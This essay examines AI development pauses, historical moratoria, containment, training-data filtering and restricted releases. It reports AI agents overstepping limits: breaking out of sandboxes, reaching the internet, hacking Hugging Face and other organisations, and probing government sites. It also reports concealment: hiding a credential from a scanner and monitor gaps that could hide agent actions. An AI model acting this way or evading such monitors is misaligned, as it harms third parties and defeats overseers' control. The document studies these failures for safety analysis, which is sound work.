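| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | A new funding policy | Under a year | 38 months |
| Nuclear tests | None agreed; talks on a treaty continued | A year at first | 34 months |
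| Boeing 737 MAX | Approved changes to software, wiring and training | A few months | 20 months |

The condition for ending the 737 MAX grounding was the most informative, because engineers knew what had gone wrong and could test whether they had fixed it. A fixed end date would not have shown whether the software was safe. The gain-of-function pause could end as soon as officials adopted a policy, whether or not the policy made the research safer. The biologists at Asilomar could not diagnose the danger, but they could make the effects of the new genes matter less by using bacteria that cannot survive outside the laboratory.

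The nuclear powers had no such option. They could have spent ten years on detection and warhead safety and still wanted to test, because each wanted an advantage over the other. When rivalry is the reason for a dangerous activity, only a settlement between the rivals removes that reason. The moratorium gave the nuclear powers time to negotiate a settlement but did not make them more willing to reach one.

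An AI company that stops because its test environment leaks is in much the same position as Boeing when its planes were grounded, because it can find the leak, close it and check that the fix worked. A company that stops because some future model might deceive its developers is closer to the biologists who paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. Its problem is harder, though, because a capable model, unlike a weakened bacterium, may work against its containment. If the company is racing a rival, it also has the problem the nuclear powers faced.

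These comparisons show that a worldwide scientific community can stop for seven months without any law, and that a halt planned for a year can last three. But four cases can't show how often pauses work. Like the railway, the reactor and the baggage system, they are famous cases rather than a fair sample, and they leave out technologies that nobody stopped and small halts that ended quietly. In three of the four, the people who called the halt could also identify particular experiments, explosions or aircraft, whereas it may be harder to say where dangerous AI research begins.

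### Why a fall in a rare risk is hard to observe

When a catastrophe is rare, a few years without one are little evidence that a pause reduced the risk. If gain-of-function research had a 1 percent chance each year of starting a pandemic, there would have been a 97 percent chance of it starting none during the 38-month pause even if all the work had continued.

Longer periods without a catastrophe are weaker evidence of safety than one might expect. If catastrophes happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance of getting through n years without one is e^(−rn), which is about 5 percent when rn is 3. So n years without a catastrophe rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above 3/n. Showing in this way that reforms had reduced the risk to 1 in 200 a year would take 600 years without a catastrophe.

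The same formula shows why aviation is different. Before the grounding, the 737 MAX had about three fatal crashes per million flights. At that rate, the chance of a million flights without a crash would have been only 5 percent, yet the repaired fleet flew well over a million within a few years without another crash of this kind. Together with the known cause and the tested repair, this record is strong evidence that the risk fell. Such evidence is available only because airliners make so many flights and one crash does not end aviation, whereas nobody can repeat the development of superintelligence a million times.

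Even after large numbers of people have been exposed to a technology, it may be unclear whether it is harmful if the harm is slow or has many other causes. In the late 1950s, some polio vaccine contained SV40, the monkey virus from Berg's postponed experiment. Data available in 1973 on several million recipients suggested no change in their cancer rates, but scientists at a meeting that year still thought a fuller search was needed. It may also be unclear whether a technology caused a catastrophe. Years after COVID-19 appeared, scientists and intelligence agencies still disagreed about whether it came from a laboratory.

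A halt that follows an accident, as with the 737 MAX and the gain-of-function funding, can also seem more effective than it was, because accidents sometimes cluster by chance. A laboratory that has had two mishaps in one summer will probably have fewer the next summer even if it changes nothing, and whoever imposed a pause in between may take credit for the drop. This objection does not apply to the 737 MAX, because investigators found a fault common to both crashes.

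Regulators can count the smaller, more frequent failures that usually come before a disaster. Lipsitch argues that a laboratory pandemic would most likely start with a worker who becomes infected without noticing and goes home, so it makes sense to track infections among laboratory staff. The Asilomar statement likewise called for research on whether altered bacteria escape and survive. For AI, regulators might count how often a model breaks out of a test or conceals what it has done. Such counts are useful only if people report failures honestly and the small failures have the same causes as a disaster. A falling count could also mean that models have become better at hiding what they do.

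## Pauses at AI companies and what followed

AI models repeatedly escaped from test environments or worked around restrictions in 2026, and their developers sometimes stopped work in response. OpenAI halted parts of its development three times, and Anthropic stopped some of its training and testing. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, so they can't show directly whether the halts made one less likely. They can show what a company fixes during a halt and how soon another problem occurs. Most of the evidence comes from the companies.

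| What OpenAI halted | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a long-running model | The model worked around restrictions | Not stated |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that the next model could be very good at hacking | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
| Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet | 11 days |

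### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the halt to internal use. The company had built a general-purpose model to work alone on difficult problems for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff access and monitored what happened.

Earlier models usually gave up when they hit a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. During one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on an internal message channel, although the public instructions for the task asked for results on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran code, and then posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly withdrew them, but other people had already seen the method and later used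 it in their own entries. In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this tendency. The company suspended internal use and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this one to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless by itself. The monitor can interrupt a session and alert the user.

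Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. By 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks, and the company had seen no serious circumvention. It did not say what it had lost because of the halt.

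Replaying old failures is a sensible way to check a repair, but OpenAI designed the safeguards with those failures in mind, so the test is easy to pass. It can't show how well the safeguards work against tricks nobody has seen yet. The weeks without detected incidents afterwards are only as reassuring as the monitor is reliable, because a model that got past it would leave the same clean record.

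The episode supports one argument against halting too early, because the faults appeared only when people used the model. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. If it had never switched the model on, it would have avoided the incidents but not learned about the tendency behind them. Learning this way is acceptable only while the first failures are small, and the attack in July was much more serious.

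### After the attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). They were running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected the sandbox to contain them. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it used in its public products at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the attack.

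OpenAI had a second reason to stop. Astra, its next flagship model, had not been involved in the attack, but early evidence suggested that it might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work that ran code or used tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

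OpenAI held back its largest planned training run but continued smaller runs and tests under stricter controls. It restarted the largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs a few days later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI had said from the start that it would eventually release Astra. OpenAI was therefore deciding when and how to proceed, and had apparently already ruled out cancellation before the work was finished.

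During the halt, OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and its other systems, and removed shared services that an attacker might exploit. It also extended its monitoring, which had covered internal use and the largest training runs but not all other work with tools. Under the new system, detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

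OpenAI says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. The only figure it gives is that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation being monitored. A company with a fixed amount of compute would therefore have about 17 percent less for the work itself. Over about three months, that loss would equal the compute left idle by stopping the same work completely for two weeks. The lasting effect of this pause may therefore be slower research after it ends.

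Much of the work applied known precautions more widely. That can lower risk, as a discovery can, but a company may not have to stop training to do it. OpenAI could have improved its sandboxes while the runs continued, though the old ones would have been exposed to more attempts in the meantime. The benefit of the pause is the danger avoided during those weeks, plus any repairs that OpenAI would have made later or not at all if its engineers had been busy with training. Nobody outside the company can tell how much those repairs added.

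OpenAI later reported that Astra behaved better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI recreated the conditions of the July incident and planted decoys to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

The result is encouraging about Astra but gives little evidence about the effect of the pause. OpenAI credits the improvement to several long-running projects, some of which changed the pre-training, so part of it would probably have come without a halt. The company also designed the tests after studying the incident, and they cover only that kind of misbehaviour. Even a perfect score on them leaves some doubt, because a model that made no attempt in 100 tests could still make one almost 3 percent of the time, which would matter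 a great deal over thousands of runs.

### The September escape

On 20 September, less than a month after the largest run restarted, an agent in a different kind of exercise reached the internet. It was supposed to identify a person from biographical clues, using an offline copy of the web. When the search tool returned nothing useful, the agent tried and failed to query other search engines. It then guessed that the question might come from a public test of search ability, and searched a stored copy of that test for the answer. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the agent then found a gap in the network filter and contacted a public chatbot.

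The model asked the chatbot a simple question about France and then sent 18 more requests for help with the task. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the automatic stop did not work. Staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports. If the alert was the most urgent kind, staff took five times as long as the rules announced in August allowed.

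OpenAI's report dates the incident to 20 September, but NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated article, gives 2 September. The earlier date is probably a misprint, because OpenAI later said it had resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

Reports also differ about the cause of the halt. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) places the halt hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. In one case, agents found keys for retrieving data from the Department of Education, and in another they copied public financial information to another site. They obtained nothing secret. These disclosures may have added to the pressure, but OpenAI's report attributes the halt to the escape on 20 September.

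OpenAI first stopped the affected training run. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. By OpenAI's wording, this pause did not cover weaker models. The 11 days are counted from the incident, and the wider pause began within the next five days, so it lasted between six and 11 days.

The company decided it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. The 737 MAX's return to service also depended on a tested repair.

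OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, which had behaved this way even though its training had correctly penalised such behaviour. The company hasn't abandoned the line of research that produced the model.

### What OpenAI found while it was stopped

To test its defences, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in publicly available software that OpenAI uses, and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. They used these to leave their sandboxes, move between systems, communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from and reach the internet.

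After the July attack, OpenAI had cut many of its research systems' connections to the internet but kept some for purposes such as recording data and checking logins. The agents found weaknesses in almost all the services that provided these connections, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The September escape was therefore part of a wider security problem.

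OpenAI corrected the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. One flaw was in a data compression tool that much of the internet relies on. The tool's developers had removed the cause from the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The release also made the tool's other users safer, a benefit that calculations of a single company's risk leave out.

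The company also drew some reassurance from the exercise. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which the company said the tests had revealed no easy way for the agents to reach the internet while staying hidden from its monitoring. This does not rule out a route that is difficult for today's models, which a later model may be able to use.

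OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, but without internet access for frontier models in training. It intends to keep this restriction until it has adequate safeguards, and cites the current state of alignment research as one reason. In other words, the company does not yet trust its models to respect a boundary they can cross, so it has chosen containment, as the biologists at Asilomar did.

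These repairs could reduce total risk, not just delay it. Each weakness OpenAI fixed would otherwise have remained during later runs, when more capable models could have exploited it more effectively. The size of the reduction depends on how many other weaknesses remain and on whether a catastrophe would start with an escape during training. A model could also do serious harm through access that a company or its customers deliberately give it.

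### Did the August pause fail?

OpenAI wrote that its safety argument for the run involved in the September incident had assumed that the model could not reach the internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident showed that the first assumption was wrong, even though the August pause had been largely about isolating such work. The monitoring did raise an alert, but the automatic stop that should have followed did not work.

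One incident can't show that the August pause had no effect. The escape came 23 days after the largest run restarted. If such incidents happen at random at a constant rate, a 23-day wait is compatible with an average interval of about six days to two and a half years. OpenAI could therefore have had an escape in September even if the pause had made escapes much rarer.

The number of incidents also depends on how much the models do. A single escape would be alarming in 100 runs but might be an improvement on July in a million. Because the models were becoming more capable, an unchanged failure rate could mean that the safeguards had improved just enough to keep up.

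The consequences were milder in September, when an agent asked a chatbot for help, than in July, when agents broke into five companies' systems. But the July agents were taking a test of hacking skills, whereas the September agent was trying to identify someone. The difference in harm may therefore come from the tasks, from better safeguards or from luck.

A better test would be to run the same red-teaming agents in the old and new research environments, with nothing valuable within reach, and compare how often they escape. This would measure how well the repairs work against known kinds of attack, but not how well they would work against future models. A company could run the test without waiting for accidents and could let outsiders check the results.

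Delays in reporting make a period with few reported incidents hard to interpret. The incidents on government websites happened in the summer and became public in late September. OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity since July, and by 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. A careful review uncovers old incidents, so it can make the record look worse even while the danger is falling. Later reviews may also find incidents in months that currently have none on record.

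OpenAI also did not announce until 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. In the meantime, people relying on public statements could not have known whether the pause was still in force, let alone whether the company had met its conditions. A government that wanted to count on such pauses would need to know sooner.

### Two outside researchers at OpenAI

The most independent evidence comes from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They worked under escort, on computers that stayed in the building.

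The researchers examined the system and found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security limits and act with all the permissions of the person using them. These findings do not show that an agent had used any of the weaknesses.

METR and Redwood's review overlapped with the summer's halts but did not evaluate them. It covered OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review. The review can therefore show that the old monitoring had serious gaps, but not whether the new monitoring closed them. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published a summary on 22 October.

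The findings weaken OpenAI's statement of 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention by its long-running model. OpenAI made that statement one day before the end of the period the researchers examined. If the monitoring of the long-running model had the same gap, the company might not have noticed an agent that hid its actions, though there is no evidence that this happened.

The terms of the review limit what the public can learn from it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and let the company remove sensitive information. They have no right to disclose those removals themselves. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a weakness could help attackers, and companies fear that evaluators might take their methods to rivals. But readers cannot tell whether a missing passage would have helped an attacker or embarrassed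 OpenAI. The two groups expect future reviews to be more open.

OpenAI had little to gain from admitting that its automatic stop had failed or that its safety argument rested on a false assumption, so these admissions are fairly credible. Outsiders most need to check its claim that it has solved the problems and can resume, because it has much more to gain from saying so.

### What Anthropic stopped

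According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. A month later, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, compared this halt with OpenAI's.

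Anthropic decided which activities to stop based on how risky they were. This is less disruptive than stopping all training, but it works only if the company can tell which environments are dangerous. The September escape at OpenAI suggests that this can be difficult, because it began with an ordinary search exercise about a person's biography, where an attack is harder to anticipate than in a hacking test.

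Halting the evaluations removed a source of harm, because the evaluations had themselves become dangerous. But they also measured how dangerous the models were, so a company that halts them while it keeps developing knows less about each new model. Such a halt makes most sense if it is short and the company uses it to build a safer test, or if the company holds back stronger models until testing resumes.

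Anthropic later decided to postpone the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. The value of this pause depends mainly on how long it delays dangerous capabilities, and Lifland put that delay at only two or three days. A pause for repairs, by contrast, can be worthwhile even if it causes almost no delay. OpenAI would have kept its repairs even if it had made up all 11 days lost in September by working faster in October.

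### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

The companies' pauses have no comparison group. Nobody can observe what would have happened at OpenAI in September 2026 if it had not stopped in August, and too few similar companies exist to stand in for it. In 2023, one country lost access to a popular AI product while its neighbours kept it, which does allow a comparison.

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. Ten days earlier, a fault had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and some subscribers' payment details. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing kept children under 13 from using it. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy.

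In April the authority listed its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, name a proper legal basis for doing so and ask users to confirm their age. It also had to let people object to the use of their data and have false information about them corrected or deleted. Stronger age checks could come later. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. It offered deletion but said correcting what the model had learned was technically impossible at the time.

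The conditions were clear and quick to meet, and the suspension gave people rights they had not had before. OpenAI could meet the conditions without anyone understanding the model better. It added notices, forms and an age question to a system that still made false statements about people. The authority continued its investigation after the service returned, so it had not settled all its concerns when the suspension ended.

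David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the suspension to measure how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they compared the output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, in Italy and other European countries. They subtracted the change in output elsewhere from the change in Italy over the same days, to remove the effect of anything that affected programmers everywhere, such as a shared public holiday.

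A study of Italy's order against ChatGPT found that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools to bypass internet restrictions, including Tor, which hides a user's location. Output probably recovered partly because people regained access with these tools and partly because they returned to older methods of work. The study can't separate the two for each programmer, because it doesn't show who was using ChatGPT before or after the order.

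In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more than 36,000 users and found mixed effects. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the suspension, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The first study's 50 percent is therefore a poor estimate of what people lose when an AI service disappears. Even with a comparison group, results can vary widely when the period is as short as four weeks and the measure is as rough as the amount of code.

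The workarounds are a more useful finding for anyone planning a pause. Italians could evade the block because OpenAI was still running the same model elsewhere. When a company switches off a model on its own computers, users cannot regain access by hiding their location, but they can move to a competitor's model. If a country banned a model that other countries still offered, users would probably evade the ban as Italians did. Such a ban would also leave most of the model's state hazard in place, because an AI system that could cause a catastrophe could do so from a data centre anywhere.

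## Narrowing what an AI system learns, can do or is released for

A company can narrow an AI project instead of stopping it. It can keep dangerous knowledge or harmful aims out of training, limit what the finished model will do, or limit who may use it. These measures affect different dangers.

| Cut | Misuse by customers | Misuse by someone who has the weights | Model acting against its developer |
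|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge left out of training | Lower | Lower until somebody retrains the model | Lower only if the model would need that knowledge |
| Harmful aims left out of training | Little change | Little change | Lower, if the method works |
| Limits on what the finished model does | Lower | Little change | Lower if the limits also apply inside the company |
| Limits on who may use it | Lower | No change | No change |

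Only narrowing what a system learns can avoid a step hazard, because the company then never builds the dangerous ability. Narrowing what an existing model can do or is released for can lower its state hazard. The evidence is also best for narrowing what a system learns, because researchers can train the same model with and without the dangerous material and compare the results. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic had no such comparison group.

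### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Language models learn facts from text, so a developer can try to remove the text that teaches dangerous facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on web text, with and without documents about dangerous biology. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training set. A milder version had a small language model check the flagged documents from the final stage of training and keep the harmless ones. The checking took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

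The researchers tested the models on virology and bioweapons questions that are harmless in themselves, but that a model is more likely to answer correctly if it has dangerous knowledge. They first removed questions that a model could answer by guesswork, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent on the original test. When the filtered models had to judge each answer separately, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

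O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about the subject. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps, whereas several hundred were generally enough to undo earlier safeguards, which developers had added after training. One of those safeguards failed even after retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, but this often raised their scores on the dangerous questions.

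Anthropic's researchers had a more modest result when they filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering removed about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful abilities, and preserved its useful ones. Companies also filter the data for some models they release. OpenAI did so for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies reveal very little about how they train their models. The detailed public evidence therefore comes from models much smaller than frontier models.

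### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights to find out how the effect changes with size. Models this small can't do anything dangerous, so the researchers instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them.

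Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. With medical words removed from its training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed instead, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. The models trained without medical words scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology, and about the same on other subjects.

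A model that knows nothing about a subject might also fail to recognise questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions. After this training, the model that had never seen the medical words refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it refused few ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents did worse, and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

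Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues found a similar trend in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026). Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers left viral proteins out of the training data for models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins than unfiltered models of the same size, and the gap grew with model size. They did almost as well as the unfiltered models on other proteins.

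But the filtered models also got better as they grew. From the smallest to the largest, they improved 36 percent as much as the unfiltered models did at predicting the effects of viral mutations. A company that filters its data and then builds a much larger model may still give the new model more of the unwanted ability than its previous one had.

The loss also varied widely between viruses. Most of it was in predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. A filter can therefore look effective on average but do little about a virus that people have good reason to worry about.

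### What it costs to put the knowledge back

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtering harder to undo. They removed medical documents from the training data and, every 50 steps, used some of the removed text to push the model towards worse predictions about medicine. They then measured how many tokens of medical text it took for each model to match an unfiltered one.

| Model size (million weights) | Documents filtered | Medical words filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning after training | Documents filtered, with suppression during training |
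|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, restoring the knowledge took 20 times as much training with suppression as with filtering alone. But an attacker would still need only about 2 million tokens to undo the safeguard, or 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion the model had trained on. That is the amount needed to recover the ability to predict medical text, and the model still did worse on medical questions than one with filtering alone.

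The cost is equally small. Maiwald and colleagues spent $47 to $79 on computation to restore their largest protein model's performance on viral proteins. They estimate that an attacker who already had suitable text could reverse the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

O'Brien and colleagues note that the set of test questions and texts they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and that genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. Filtering a language model's training data may therefore stop people who lack the data or the skill to retrain the model, but not a well-funded laboratory. Filtering is less effective for protein models, because many viral sequences are in public databases.

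Customers who use a model only through its developer's website cannot freely retrain it, but they can give it the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered the dangerous questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, also points out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker for a model that can combine many sources into a workable plan.

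Another approach is to let the model learn the dangerous material in a part that the developer can later delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved part of a model with 254 million weights for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only that part, which the researchers erased after training. The method slowed the learning of other subjects by 6 percent. Restoring the erased knowledge took 92 million tokens of training, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. The method copes better than filtering with mislabelled articles, because much of what the model learns from them also ends up in the reserved part.

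A developer could use this method to make two versions of a model, keeping the dangerous part only in the one for trusted users. That would be convenient, but somebody could steal the complete version.

### Leaving out harmful aims

Many of the dangers that have led companies to pause do not involve knowledge of viruses. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face using programming skills that customers want. A developer could hardly remove those skills without ruining the product, but it might influence what the model uses them for.

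Many texts about AI describe machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to behave this way from such texts. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of this material, then asked each model to choose between a safe and a harmful action in thousands of written scenarios.

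| Training data | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Ordinary text plus invented stories of badly behaved AI | 51% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% |
| Ordinary text plus invented stories of well-behaved AI | 9% |

Removing text helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The improvement carried over to scenarios the researchers had written no stories about, where harmful choices fell from 40 to 6 percent. It also persisted through further safety training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the harmful action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

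These are choices between two written options by fairly weak models, and may be poor evidence of what a strong agent does after hours of work on a difficult task. OpenAI's agent in September 2026 contacted a chatbot even though its training had penalised such behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can get from only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes.

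In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples only in the last tenth of training, so a company that discovers a problem partway through a project could apply the method to a model it already has. Filtering out knowledge, by contrast, generally means training a new model from the beginning, and each of these small models took about 20,000 hours of chip time.

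*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) also uses a removable part, in this case for unwanted behaviour. When a detector flags such behaviour during reinforcement learning, the resulting update changes only weights that the developer can later remove. The detector must catch at least some of the bad behaviour, which is difficult if the model is good at hiding it.

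### Specialised systems instead of general ones

A more ambitious proposal is to give up general models and build many specialised ones. One system might translate contracts and another predict the shapes of proteins, and neither could plan a project or write software. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that collections of such systems could provide most of what people hope to get from a superintelligence. A translation system with no internet access and no skill at hacking has few ways to escape its developer's control. Testers can also check it more thoroughly than a general model, because they know what it is supposed to do.

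Specialising an AI system reduces the risk of losing control of it more than the risk of misuse, because people can still use a specialised system to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues warn that protein models could help people design new pathogens, and developers usually publish the weights of these models.

The main objection is that general ability may return as the systems grow. A translation system needs some knowledge of law and medicine to translate legal and medical documents well, so a better system will probably have more of that knowledge. Models can also learn from very little data. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 was trained on English web pages but learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. The filtering experiments suggest that developers can slow this process, but not that they can stop it.

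General ability may also come back when people connect narrow systems to each other. If a customer connects a planning program to a coding model and a search engine, the combination may do things that none of them can do alone. The developer of each part could truthfully say that its own system was narrow. A regulator would have to look at the combinations, and people would build many of them after the parts were on the market.

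Specialisation therefore works best if somebody controls what the systems can connect to. If general models are already widely available from other companies, a company that builds a narrow one makes its own project safer but reduces the world's risk very little.

### Restricted and shelved releases

OpenAI made the public version of its GPT-6 Astra model refuse advanced hacking requests and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking ability. Anthropic also limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview.

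Refusals are the weaker of these protections. Developers use classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, to catch what the model does not refuse. Rathi and Radford note that people have found ways around even these that take little effort. Limiting access to a short list of users gives better protection, as long as their accounts are secure, because people without access have a harder time tricking the model.

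In September 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training, so the decision paused one version of the model rather than cancelling the project. The pause lowers total risk only if further training corrects the fault, or if OpenAI abandons the model when training fails to correct it.

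Cancelling a public launch leaves most of the danger from such a fault in place inside the company. Staff may still run the model, someone may steal it, and further training gives it more chances to overstep its limits. The attack on Hugging Face and the September escape both happened during tests or training, before any customer was involved. Training without internet access reduces this danger.

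A restricted release can increase the danger inside the company. If a developer keeps its strongest model for its own research, fewer outsiders can find that model's faults, and the developer may build the next one sooner. A company that withholds a model for safety reasons should therefore limit internal use too.

### How long a withheld ability stays scarce

A restriction on one company's model protects the public only until somebody else offers the same ability. This happens at the latest when an open-weight model catches up, because its users can remove any safeguards. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. The gap was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

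Open models seem to lag somewhat further behind in hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a different set of hacking tests, so it is unclear whether the gap is still shrinking.

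If AISI's figures also apply to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, open models will match its hacking ability between January and April 2027. It could take longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, although it adds that poor hosting may make open models look worse in private tests than they are.

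The hardest skills may also spread more slowly than the average suggests. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model did better than GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest stages. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

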